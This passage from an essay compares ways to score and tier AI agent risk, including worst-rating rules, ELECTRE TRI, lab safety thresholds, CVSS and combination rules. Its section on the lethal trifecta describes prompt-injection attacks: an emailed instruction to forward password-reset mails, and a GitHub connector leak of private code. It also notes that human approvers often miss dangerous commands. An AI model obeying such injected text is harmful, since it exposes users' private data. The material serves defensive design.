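*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how well an AI system suits a job, given its memory, reasoning and other abilities. Strength in one ability can often make up for weakness in another, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive until they have learned the movements. A lower p gives weak abilities more influence. Prunty and colleagues settle on the geometric mean as a midpoint.

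The United Nations' Human Development Index combines measures of health, education and income. It was a plain average of the three until 2010, when the UN switched to a geometric mean. A country with 0.3 for health and 0.9 for the other two would get 0.70 under the old rule and 0.62 under the new one, so good schools and high incomes no longer fully make up for short lives.

In both cases a high rating is good. When a high rating means danger, the geometric mean allows more offsetting than a plain average. The table compares an agent with one extreme rating to an agent with moderate ratings on all four factors, which are equally weighted and rated from 0 to 10.

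| Rule | Ratings 9, 1, 1, 1 | Ratings 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 1.7 | 3 |
| Average (p = 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Quadratic mean (p = 2) | 4.6 | 3 |
| Power mean with p = 10 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Highest rating | 9 | 3 |

Designers who want to use the geometric mean can first reverse the scale by subtracting each rating from 10. The first agent then has safety ratings of 1, 9, 9 and 9, with a geometric mean of 5.2. The moderate agent gets 7, so the first agent now rates as less safe. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reverses a scale in this way. It takes the weighted geometric mean of a model's safety score and 100 minus its capability score, so that a high number is good in both. With equal weights, a model that scores 90 for safety and 90 for capability gets √(90 × 10) = 30, where a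 plain average of 90 and 10 would give 50.

If the scale stays as it is, p has to be above 1, and how far above depends on the cut-off and the number of factors. Suppose an agent has a 10 on one of ten equally weighted factors and a 0 on the rest. Its power mean is 10 × (1/10)^(1/p), which is 1 when p is 1 and 3.2 when p is 2. It reaches a cut-off of 7 when p is about 6.5. At that value of p or higher, any agent with a 10 reaches the cut-off, however low its other ratings are. An agent with one 9 and nine 0s would still get only 6.3 when p is about 6.5.

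### Smoothing the maximum

If the highest rating alone decides, then one careless rating can decide too. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, face this problem when three language models judge how harmful an answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They combine the three judgements with

τ × log((e^(x₁/τ) + e^(x₂/τ) + e^(x₃/τ)) / 3)

The formula gives a result close to the average when τ is large and close to the maximum when τ is small. Abhishek and colleagues set τ at 0.2. If one judge gives 0.9 and the other two give 0.1, the average is 0.37, the maximum is 0.9 and the formula gives 0.69. One judge's high score therefore has a large effect on the result but doesn't determine it alone.

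A scheme could apply the same formula to an agent's factors, but it would need a smaller τ. With ten factors and a τ of 0.2, an agent with a 1 on one factor and a 0 on the others scores only 0.55. The agent would score 0.7 if τ were about 0.13.

To combine different kinds of harm, such as bias and unreliable information, Abhishek and colleagues use another formula:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

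H is never lower than the highest of the four ratings, so a low rating can't offset a high one. But mild ratings still add up. Four ratings of 0.5 give an H of 0.94, while one rating of 0.9 and three zeros give 0.9. High scores also bunch together near 1. On the 5% of prompts where each model did worst, ten of the eleven models tested averaged between 0.96 and 1. Abhishek and colleagues therefore prefer −log(1 − H), which spreads the same ten models between 3.5 and 8.4.

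### The average in TrustX ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is a worst-rating rule for agents, although its formula includes an average. An assessor rates twelve factors from 1 to 3, including autonomy, blast radius, memory, reversibility and data sensitivity. The assessor also places the agent on a separate autonomy scale from L1 to L5. The published conditions are:

- Low if every factor is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
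- Medium if the highest rating is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5.
- High if any factor is 3, or if the agent is at L5, where the user can only watch.

The designers keep the average because, they write, it helps to separate Low from Medium. Under these conditions it can't. If every factor is 1, the average is exactly 1, so the limit of 1.5 has no effect. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one rating above 1, which already rules out Low. And a single 3 makes an agent High whatever its average is. The highest rating alone therefore determines the tier that the factors produce. (L3 and L4 also lift an agent that is "borderline" between Low and Medium, but the conditions on the factors leave no borderline.)

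An additive score can reproduce this rule. Suppose each 1 gets no points, each 2 gets one point and each 3 gets thirteen, with cut-offs at 1 and 13. Twelve 2s add up to only 12, so reaching High takes at least one 3. Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) use the same idea in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I* to show that a rule under which any one factor is enough is a special case of an additive one. A 3 can be offset in an ordinary score because the levels are coded as 1, 2 and 3.

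The designers of TrustX ARC rate seven typical agents.

| Sample agent | Ratings of 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 4 | 2.33 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 4 | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support tool | 1 | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | 0 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |

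The decision support tool is the designers' best argument for their rule. It only gives advice, and its average score is below 1.5, which hides the fact that it works with regulated data such as medical records. The inbox cleaner would also be High, because it deletes mail permanently.

None of the seven agents is rated Low. The autocomplete tool only suggests code that a programmer can ignore, and the designers' table of coding assistants lists Low as the expected tier for that type. But the tool is rated Medium because it remembers the session and can see internal code. A Low rating would require a 1 on all twelve factors, which means no memory, no internal data and a human in the loop for every action.

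If the average separated Low from Medium, all three Medium agents in the table would be Low. That seems right for the autocomplete tool, but not for the transaction agent, which can spend money. The designers write that Medium is arguably the lowest suitable tier for a transaction agent that deals with customers. A better fix would be to decide for each factor whether a score of 2 is serious enough to rule out Low.

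### The price of "any 3 is High"

Suppose each of the twelve factors independently has a 10% chance of a 3. The share of agents that are High is then

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

If the same proportion held for the Defense Department's 103,000 agents, about 74,000 would need the strictest controls. In TrustX ARC, these include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval.

In practice, ratings are rarely independent. If the same 10% of agents had all the 3s, only 10% would be High. The share can also exceed 72% if companies avoid combining dangerous capabilities, which spreads the 3s over more agents. Adding factors can only raise an agent's tier. With twenty independent factors instead of twelve, 88% would be High.

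Rating errors accumulate too. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly giving one on each factor. The agent then has a 22% chance of ending up in High. Rating another factor too low can't offset a mistaken 3, as it partly could in a sum. These errors mostly make controls too strict, which is safer than making them too loose, but a company still has to pay for the extra controls.

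The rule gives owners mixed incentives. The owner of the decision support tool can get it into Medium by removing the regulated data, which a safety team would want. But the physical agent has four 3s, so fixing up to three of them doesn't lower its tier. Under a sum, owners can lower the tier by splitting an agent in two, but that doesn't easily work under this rule. One of the parts still has the 3, and TrustX ARC gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it.

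### Voting on the tier

ELECTRE TRI is a family of sorting methods from the school of the French decision theorist Bernard Roy. It gives every factor a vote, and an extreme rating can block the result. Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, II*, describe it for categories that run from bad to good. Adapted to danger ratings, it works like this:

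1. For every tier except the riskiest, write a boundary profile. It contains the highest acceptable rating on each factor for that tier.
2. Give each factor a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and choose a majority level between 0.5 and 1.
3. Start with the safest tier. Add up the weights of the factors on which the agent is at or below the boundary.
4. If the total reaches the majority level, check for a veto. A veto applies if any rating is above its boundary by at least a set margin.
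5. An agent with a majority and no veto gets that tier. Otherwise, repeat the test for the next tier. An agent that fails every test goes into the riskiest tier.

In this example, three agents are rated from 0 to 10 on four factors. On every factor, the boundary is 3 for Low and 6 for Medium. The majority level is 0.7, and a rating 4 points above its boundary is a veto.

| Agent | Autonomy (weight 0.3) | Tools (0.3) | Data (0.2) | Memory (0.2) | Weighted average | Tier |
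|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | Low |
| Purchasing agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | Medium |
| Server agent | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | High |

The help-desk assistant is within the Low boundary on everything except memory, so the agreement is 0.8. Its memory score of 6 is below 7, where the veto starts, so the assistant is still rated Low.

The purchasing agent is within the Low boundary only on memory, which gives an agreement of 0.2. It is within the Medium boundary on all four factors, so it is classified as Medium.

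The server agent can wipe a company's public website, but it needs approval for nearly everything, handles no private data and starts each session afresh. It meets the Low boundary on three factors with a total weight of 0.7, just enough for a majority, but its score of 10 for tools triggers the veto. The same thing happens at the Medium boundary, where 10 is 4 points above the boundary's score of 6, so the agent is rated High.

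All three agents have the same weighted average, so an additive score with these weights would have to put them in the same tier.

The steps above follow the version of ELECTRE TRI that Bouyssou and Marchant call pessimistic, in which an agent has to earn a safe tier. In the optimistic version, an agent misses a tier only if the boundary profile is clearly safer. The Low boundary is safer than the server agent only on tools, whose weight of 0.3 isn't a majority, so the optimistic version would put the server agent in Low. A company that uses the method for safety should choose the pessimistic version.

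### What non-compensatory sorting discards

Bouyssou and Marchant give a general form for rules like this. A two-tier rule is a non-compensatory sorting model if designers can define it with a set of acceptable ratings for each factor and a list of the groups of factors that are important enough to decide the tier. Adding a factor to a listed group must always give another listed group. An agent gets the safer tier exactly when the factors on which its ratings are acceptable form a listed group. With more tiers, each boundary has its own sets and its own list, and the standards for a safer tier must be at least as strict as those for a riskier one.

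This model reduces each rating to acceptable or unacceptable at each boundary. The purchasing agent's 4 for tools counts against Low just as much as a 6 would. Once a rating is acceptable, lowering it further never helps, so an agent can't make up for dangerous tools by handling even less private data. With the vetoes included, the eleven possible ratings in the example fall into just four groups: 0 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9, and 10.

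Because these rules ignore the distances between levels, the choice of codes doesn't matter. Codes of 1, 2, 3 and codes of 1, 2, 4 produce the same tiers, as long as the boundaries change to match. Designers who have only ordinal ratings lose little, because they never knew the distances. The loss is larger when a factor has real units, such as euros a day. An agent that can spend one euro more than the limit gets the same "no" as one that can spend fifty times the limit, unless a veto separates them.

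But a method that is "non-compensatory" in this sense can still assign a low tier despite one bad rating. Without the veto, the server agent would be Low, because its three harmless factors would form a majority despite the 10 for tools. If the majority level is 1, every factor must pass, and the method becomes a worst-rating rule. TrustX ARC's factor rule is this special case, with a boundary of 1 for Low and 2 for Medium. At lower majority levels, only the vetoes protect against a single extreme danger, so designers should set the veto margins before they debate the weights.

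The agreement step also adds up weights, like an additive score, but it is less sensitive to their exact values because they only determine which groups of factors reach the majority level. In the example, any three factors reach that level but no two do, so weights of 0.25 each would produce the same tiers. The weights also don't depend on the scales' units, so experts can reasonably use them to express importance.

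The agreement is a sum with a cut-off, so it can't reproduce a policy with two separate dangerous pairs, such as private data with messaging and untrusted input with payments. The general model can, because its list of groups doesn't have to come from weights. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2021) point out this difference in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*.

Bouyssou and colleagues also describe a version of ELECTRE TRI in which a rating that narrowly misses the boundary can count as partial agreement. In their example, high ratings are good, the boundary is 8, 7 and 5 on three equally weighted criteria, and the majority level is 0.6. A rating up to one point short counts in full, a rating 1.5 points short counts as half, and a rating two points short counts for nothing. An option rated 7, 5.5 and 3.5 has an agreement of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67, and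 passes. If the first rating drops to 6.5, the option fails, but raising the second to 6 lets it pass again. They call this "locally compensatory". A designer can therefore make a boundary less abrupt, but only by allowing some offsetting close to it.

### Separate thresholds for each danger

The companies that build the most powerful models generally set a separate threshold for each domain of danger, and crossing any one of them is enough to require safeguards. They rarely add up dangers across domains.

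Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds, each with its own safeguards. The thresholds cover help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A model that is harmless in one domain gets no credit for that in another. If a model could help people with basic training make a known type of weapon, it needs filters that block dangerous answers, restrictions on access and protection against theft. A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers needs other measures, such as central logs of all critical AI development.

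These thresholds are written standards that people have to interpret, with no numerical scale. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed one. Without scores to add up, a low score on one capability can't cancel a high score on another, but an evaluator who is reluctant to trigger expensive safeguards can still read the evidence generously and conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold.

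OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, High and Critical, each with specific commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical in any area. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching Critical in cybersecurity was enough to require stronger safeguards.

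An average could have missed such a model. Suppose a company scored each of the three areas 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical. A model that was Critical in cybersecurity and below High in the other two would average 0.67, while a model that was High in all three would average 1.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, also relies on capability levels. A Google DeepMind post (2025, updated April 2026) describes adding "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. OpenAI's rules may change soon, because the company was revising its framework, according to Constantin's August article *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

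Separate thresholds miss any danger outside the chosen domains, however large. OpenAI's 2025 update moved persuasion out of its framework, and it lists long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests as research topics, without the thresholds that apply to tracked areas. Separate thresholds also miss a model that is just below the threshold in every area, even if its abilities are more dangerous in combination.

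The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties for such models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also place a model in the category using the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the model's number of parameters, training data and compute, types of input and output, tested abilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), reach among businesses and number of registered users.

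Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission has to consider together, without weights or a total, and meeting one doesn't automatically lead to designation. For example, a model is presumed to have a large impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but that settles only one criterion. An unusually dangerous ability could justify a designation even if the model has few users, or the small number of users could count in the developer's favour. This flexibility suits a regulator that examines a handful of models and has to give reasons for its decisions, but the criteria would be much harder to apply consistently to 100,000 agents.

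### Is the top tier too crowded?

Critics can fairly object that these rules put too many agents in the top tier and then treat them all alike. TrustX ARC addresses the first half of this objection. It accepts that strict controls might discourage useful products, such as the software NHS doctors use to turn conversations with patients into notes, but argues that early warnings help developers build in safeguards and that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". This may answer the worry about innovation, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. If three quarters of all agents are High, reviewers will start approving them without checking, and the label will no longer protect anyone.

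Agents crowd into High mostly because a top rating is easy to get. One area is also enough under OpenAI's rule, yet no model reached Critical before Astra. If a company has twelve independent factors and wants no more than 10% of its agents in High, each factor can give a 3 to only about one agent in 114. TrustX ARC gives a 3 for long-term memory, which many ordinary assistants have. A company could instead reserve the 3 for agents whose memory also affects other users and give the rest a 2. Similarly, in the hospital studies, a single abnormal vital sign predicted trouble much better when the limit was extreme.

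Requiring more than one 3 would also put fewer agents in High, but it would allow some offsetting again. With a 10% chance of a 3 on each factor, 34% of agents would have at least two and 11% would have at least three. A rule that required three would take the decision support tool and the tool-using agent out of High. Letting low scores elsewhere offset a 3 might be reasonable for long-term memory, but hardly for irreversible harm. A company could therefore let a single 3 on any of a few factors put an agent in High, and require several 3s among the others.

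A worst-rating rule can't distinguish an agent with one 3 from an agent with ten, which is the second half of the objection. But reviewers can safely use a score within a tier to decide which agents to look at first, because a low score no longer exempts an agent from the controls. The choice of score still affects the order. TrustX ARC's tool-using agent comes before its physical agent when they are ranked by average, but after it when they are ranked by number of 3s. The second order is probably better, since the physical agent's 3s include blast radius and irreversibility.

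Worst-case scores can also make differences between models clearer. Emmerson and colleagues asked 18 models several versions of the same test questions and compared each model's average result with its worst result on each question. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points, depending on the model, so the worst case separated some models more than the average did. They took the worst of several answers to one question rather than the worst of several risk factors, but the arithmetic is similar.

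Agents in the same tier don't need identical controls. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% of compute, and few companies would want to use that much for every agent with a single 3. TrustX ARC already has a checklist of further risks, such as personal data and financial transactions, that affects which controls it recommends without changing the tier. A company could do the same with the twelve factors, adding controls specific to each factor that scores a 3. The decision support tool would then get strict rules on data access and logging, and the server agent would get limits on what it can delete.

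## Can a scheme rate combinations directly?

A scheme can rate combinations directly, most simply by listing the dangerous ones. A worst-rating rule can't do this because it uses each factor's rating separately. Under that rule, an agent whose ratings are all individually acceptable gets a low tier, even if two of its capabilities are dangerous together. Some schemes go further and use a table to look up the tier for an agent's whole profile, or add terms for pairs of factors to a score.

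### Three capabilities that leak data

Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the best-known dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal private data through an agent that can access it, read text from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. Willison explains that language models follow instructions they find in text and can't reliably tell who wrote them. An attacker can therefore email an assistant and ask it to forward the user's password reset emails. The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

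Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in many products. One involved GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issue reports, read private code repositories and propose changes to code. An attacker could put an instruction in a public report and get the agent to include private material in a proposed change. All three capabilities came from one connector, so a scheme that counted connectors would have counted them as one.

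Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run unsupervised. It needs a person to approve its actions, or another reliable check. In Meta's example, designers could fix an email assistant that has all three by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment without real data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after approval.

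The inbox cleaner sends nothing, so the trifecta doesn't apply to it. But it opens a private mailbox and deletes messages, so if it also reads the text of incoming mail, it has all three of Meta's properties. The Rule of Two would then require a person to approve its deletions. SARS also classes the inbox cleaner as a serious risk, but requires five ratings and five weights to do so.

### A count with nothing irrelevant in it

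"At most two of three" is itself an additive score. Each property has a weight of 1, and the cut-off for supervision is 3. This works because there is only one dangerous combination and the score counts only the properties in it.

Suppose a designer adds two more properties, long-term memory and work with other agents, and gives each a weight of 1. Four of the 32 possible profiles then contain all three of Meta's properties. A cut-off of 3 flags those four but also 12 others. A cut-off of 4 misses the agent that has only Meta's three properties. The designer could give the new properties a weight of 0, but then there would be no reason to include them.

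Meta partly modelled its rule on a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The guideline, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*, lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Like Meta's rule, it covers only factors that contribute to one kind of attack.

### Are two properties always safe?

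In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an attacker can also make an agent delete or alter things. But Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system. An agent without that property can change things only where the changes don't matter much, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a company counts as sensitive. If a team forgets to list its public website as a sensitive system, an agent that can rewrite the site on strangers' instructions will pass.

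Willison worried that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. The exception would make the rule harder to remember, but not much harder to apply. A company could require supervision for any agent that reads untrusted text and can change things, and for any agent that has the full trifecta. Even a plain sum can reproduce this rule, with weights of 3 for untrusted text, 2 for changing things, and 1 each for private data and outward communication, if supervision is required at a total of 5 or more.

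Human approval is a weaker remedy than it appears. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* discusses an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's requests for approval. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, yet some of its examples depend on confirmation. Where possible, designers should remove one of the three properties rather than rely on human approval.

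A named combination can also become less dangerous as defences improve. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. By July 2026, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic had attacked Anthropic's coding agent 720 times across 72 scenarios without success. Willison wants more independent confirmation. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 72 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 4%. A determined attacker will also look for the scenarios that work.

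OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests instead. Injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers, but it has far fewer ways to send data out. Willison prefers this approach because it doesn't depend on an AI system recognising the attack. Meta intends its rule to last only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, so a company that adopts the rule should set a date to review the evidence.

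### Letting experts rank whole combinations

Several agent schemes borrow from CVSS, which no longer combines its ratings with a formula. According to NIST (2022), the US standards agency, people had questioned the version 3 formula because it had unintuitive features that the specification didn't justify. NIST tested the formula and found that it represented the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS.

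CVSS version 4.0 starts from expert opinion. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the ratings can form about 15 million profiles. That is too many for anyone to compare, so FIRST sorted the profiles into 270 sets whose members are similar in the ways that matter most.

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the six groups of ratings that define these sets. One group covers the route of attack, the privileges an attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. It gets its top level only if the attack works over a network, needs no privileges and needs no user. Four of the groups have three levels and two have two levels, which makes

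3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 324

combinations. A sixth of these are impossible, because a flaw that does no serious damage can't do serious damage to something important. That leaves 270.

FIRST then asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It treated each answer as a match result and used Elo, the chess rating system, to give each set points. In the usual chess version, a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% of the available points. Here, a lead predicts how often an expert would call one set more severe than another.

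Next, five of the more than 30 people in the group in charge of CVSS marked where the cut-offs between Low, Medium, High and Critical should fall in the ranking, and FIRST averaged their choices. FIRST assigned scores from 0 to 10 only after setting these cut-offs, giving the same score to sets in the same band with similar numbers of points. A final adjustment moves the score slightly whenever any single rating changes.

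In CVSS 4.0, a score of 7.0 marks the bottom of the range that those five people considered High. SARS borrows this cut-off, but its 7 is just 70% of the highest possible weighted sum. Nobody compared skills and decided that the ones above that point belonged together, so a 7 in SARS does not mean what it does in CVSS.

An agent scheme could copy the procedure instead of the number. AIVSS has ten properties with three levels each, which makes 59,049 possible profiles. If designers combined the properties into four groups with three levels each, there would be at most 81 sets of profiles and 3,240 pairs of sets, and a ranking algorithm wouldn't need every pair. Experts could place "acts alone on live systems with broad tools" far above "acts alone in a sandbox with broad tools" without choosing any weights.

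The method's results are still expert opinions about severity, not records of harm, and FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. Designers also have to get the grouping right before the experts start. If they put private data and outbound messaging in one group and gave an agent with either one the same level as an agent with both, no later comparison could recover the difference.

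### Tables and trees without a number

A scheme that only needs tiers can assign them without calculating a score. CERT/CC does this with SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), in which an analyst answers a few questions and a table or decision tree gives the result. CERT/CC has also rebuilt CVSS 4.0 in this form. The analyst works out the level of each of the six groups, and a table converts the six levels into a severity rating. This method gives the same ratings as the official calculator without using any numbers.

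CERT/CC prefers this version because people often misread numerical scores and then fix the wrong flaws first. It wants SSVC to use the same information as CVSS for decisions, not to replace it.

A tree can handle the company's policy with two separate dangerous pairs, which no weighted sum can reproduce:

1. Does the agent have both private data and outbound messaging? If so, it is high risk.
2. If not, does it have both untrusted input and payment authority? If so, it is high risk.
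3. Otherwise, it is not.

An owner who disagrees with the result can see which answer caused it. A tree also lets the company apply different controls to different harms. For example, it could send agents that match the first question to a data-protection team and those that match the second to the finance department, even though both groups are high risk.

OWASP is working with outside partners on SSVC-style decision trees for agent risks, which it plans to use alongside AIVSS. The trees would turn a severity band into a decision that suits the organisation. How much they help will depend on their inputs. AIVSS rated the operations agent with free access to live systems Medium because it had only three of the ten properties. Those three were autonomy, tools and control through natural language. A tree could take that combination into account only if its inputs included the individual properties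 as well as the severity band.

AIVSS already contains a table of combinations in a sense, because OWASP requires the flaw's base score to come from CVSS 4.0, which uses experts' judgement of whole combinations. AIVSS then adds a plain sum of the agent's properties.

A table with a row for every combination soon becomes too large to manage. Twelve factors with three levels each need 3¹², or 531,441, rows. A decision tree avoids most of these rows because assessors answer only the questions that still matter after their earlier answers, but someone has to choose the questions.

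### Multiplying impact by autonomy

Designers who want to keep a score can add joint terms, which some policies can't do without. *Recursive Governance* includes one such term, the product of impact and autonomy:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's impact, A is its autonomy, and T is its capped tool points. The lowest tier runs up to 15.2, and the top tier starts at 28.5.

Because of the product, one more step of autonomy adds 1.2 points for an agent with an impact of 2 and 6 points for an agent with an impact of 10. In a weighted sum, the step would add the same amount for both. The interaction is sensible because lack of supervision matters more when mistakes do more harm.

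The tools can add at most 8 points to R, which stops them from outweighing everything else and keeps the read-only indexer with 60 tools in the lowest tier. They can still decide a borderline case, so the paper's abstract goes too far when it describes a proof that tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier. An agent with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 3 scores 7.2 without tools, but with 40 read-only tools it scores 7.2 + 8 = 15.2 and moves to the middle tier. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and 11 tool points scores 28.4, and three more tools for reading internal data bring it to 29.0, which is in the top tier.

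A more serious problem is that the product leaves out the tools. A tool for wire transfers adds 2 points until the cap applies, whether a person approves every transfer or nobody checks. An agent also still stays in the lowest tier if a person approves its every action. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so nominal approval shouldn't affect the tier that much.

### A value for every set of factors

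The Choquet integral is a more general way to include interactions. Designers give a value to every set of factors instead of a weight to each factor. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding a factor never lowers the value.

Suppose the two factors are private data and outbound messaging, each rated from 0 to 1. Designers give each factor alone a value of 0.2 and the pair a value of 1. The formula counts the ratings at the pair's value up to the point where they are equal, then counts the rest of the higher rating at that factor's own value:

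C = lower rating × 1 + (higher rating − lower rating) × 0.2

| Private data | Messaging | Average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average can't separate the agents in the first two rows, but the integral gives a lower score to the agent with full access to private data and no way to send it out. Designers can also model two factors that largely duplicate each other. For example, if each had a value of 0.9 alone, either one would produce a high score and the second would add little.

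With more factors, the calculation sorts the ratings from lowest to highest. It multiplies each increase from one rating to the next by the value of the set of factors rated at least as high as the second rating, then adds the results. Twelve factors have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets. The values of the empty and full sets are fixed, so designers have to choose the other 4,094. If they allow interactions only between pairs, they have 77 values to choose, compared with 11 for a weighted average.

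For capabilities that are simply present or absent, the integral is no better than a table. It returns the value assigned to the agent's set of capabilities, so the 4,094 values are just a table of every combination. The integral is more useful with graded ratings, but all factors must then share a scale. The first two rows of the table make sense only if a 0.5 for private data is as high a rating as a 0.5 for messaging. There is also still the danger of treating "partial" as half of "full".

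### From capabilities to specific controls

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a framework that doesn't calculate a total. The framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), lists 13 capabilities, including code execution, internet access, business transactions and official communication on an organisation's behalf. It also lists four components of an agent, such as memory, and three aspects of the system's design, such as access controls.

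An organisation uses these lists to write a risk register. For each risk, it takes one item from the lists and specifies how that item could fail and what harm would follow. For instance, a malicious website could manipulate an agent through its internet access, or an agent could overwhelm a database with badly written queries through its data-management capability. Each risk comes with recommended technical controls, some of which are mandatory. The authors expect some risk to remain after an organisation has applied several controls.

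Under this approach, an agent with internet access gets the controls for internet access even if its other capabilities are harmless, so an owner can't avoid them by lowering an unrelated rating. Khoo and colleagues also rate capabilities rather than individual tools, because one tool can allow many kinds of action. Their example is GitHub's connector, the same kind of connector that combined all three parts of the trifecta.

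The framework is weaker on combinations. Its lists of 20 items, three ways to fail and nine categories of harm make 540 possible entries, though many would be nonsense. None of these entries automatically covers two capabilities together. An organisation could add "private data and outbound messaging" as its own risk, but the method doesn't prompt it to look for such pairs. Controls on each capability may still break up a dangerous pair, for example if internet access always comes with a list of permitted sites.

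Khoo and colleagues recommend keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the register from filling with speculation, but it also leaves out combinations that nobody has exploited yet.

### What it costs to name them

Twelve factors have 66 pairs and 220 triples. If a committee spent ten minutes on each of these 286 combinations, it would need about 48 hours. That is a modest amount of time for an organisation with 100,000 agents, since the committee only has to rate the combinations once for each version of the scheme. Sets of four would add another 495 combinations, but most of the dangerous ones would be dangerous only because they contained a pair or triple already on the list.

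Knowing which combinations are dangerous is harder than counting them. Willison had seen data leaks of this type in ChatGPT in April 2023 but didn't publish the trifecta until June 2025. The trifecta left out attacks that change things rather than leak data, which Meta's rule added four months later. A company that wrote its policy between the two posts could have followed the best-known advice and still treated the inbox cleaner as safe.

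A list can also give false reassurance, because an agent that matches nothing on it looks harmless. An additive score at least goes up when an agent gains a capability, even if nobody has considered how it combines with the others. A company could reduce this problem by sending unfamiliar profiles to a reviewer instead of assigning them to the lowest tier, and by adding a combination to the list after any incident the existing rules missed.

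Experts may also disagree about what belongs on the list, as Willison and Meta did about untrusted input and the power to change things. Experts disagreed about CVSS 4.0 too. FIRST notes that where the gaps in Elo points are small, several experts rejected the final order. Averaging five people's cut-offs doesn't show how far apart they were. An agent scheme should publish the spread of cut-offs, because an agent near a disputed boundary needs a closer look.

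### Half a combination in each agent

Even a complete list of high-risk combinations can fail if a company applies it to one agent at a time. Suppose one agent reads staff records but can't contact anyone outside the company, and a second sends newsletters to outside subscribers but has no private data. Neither agent is high risk under the policy that rates private data plus outbound messaging as high risk. But if the first agent passes summaries of the records to the second, the pair can leak them.

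TrustX ARC gives a system the highest tier of any agent in it, which misses the risk here because neither agent alone matches the dangerous combination. The company has to merge the connected agents' profiles, taking the highest rating for each factor, and then apply its rules to the merged profile to assign a tier. Together, the two agents have private data and outbound messaging, so the system is high risk.

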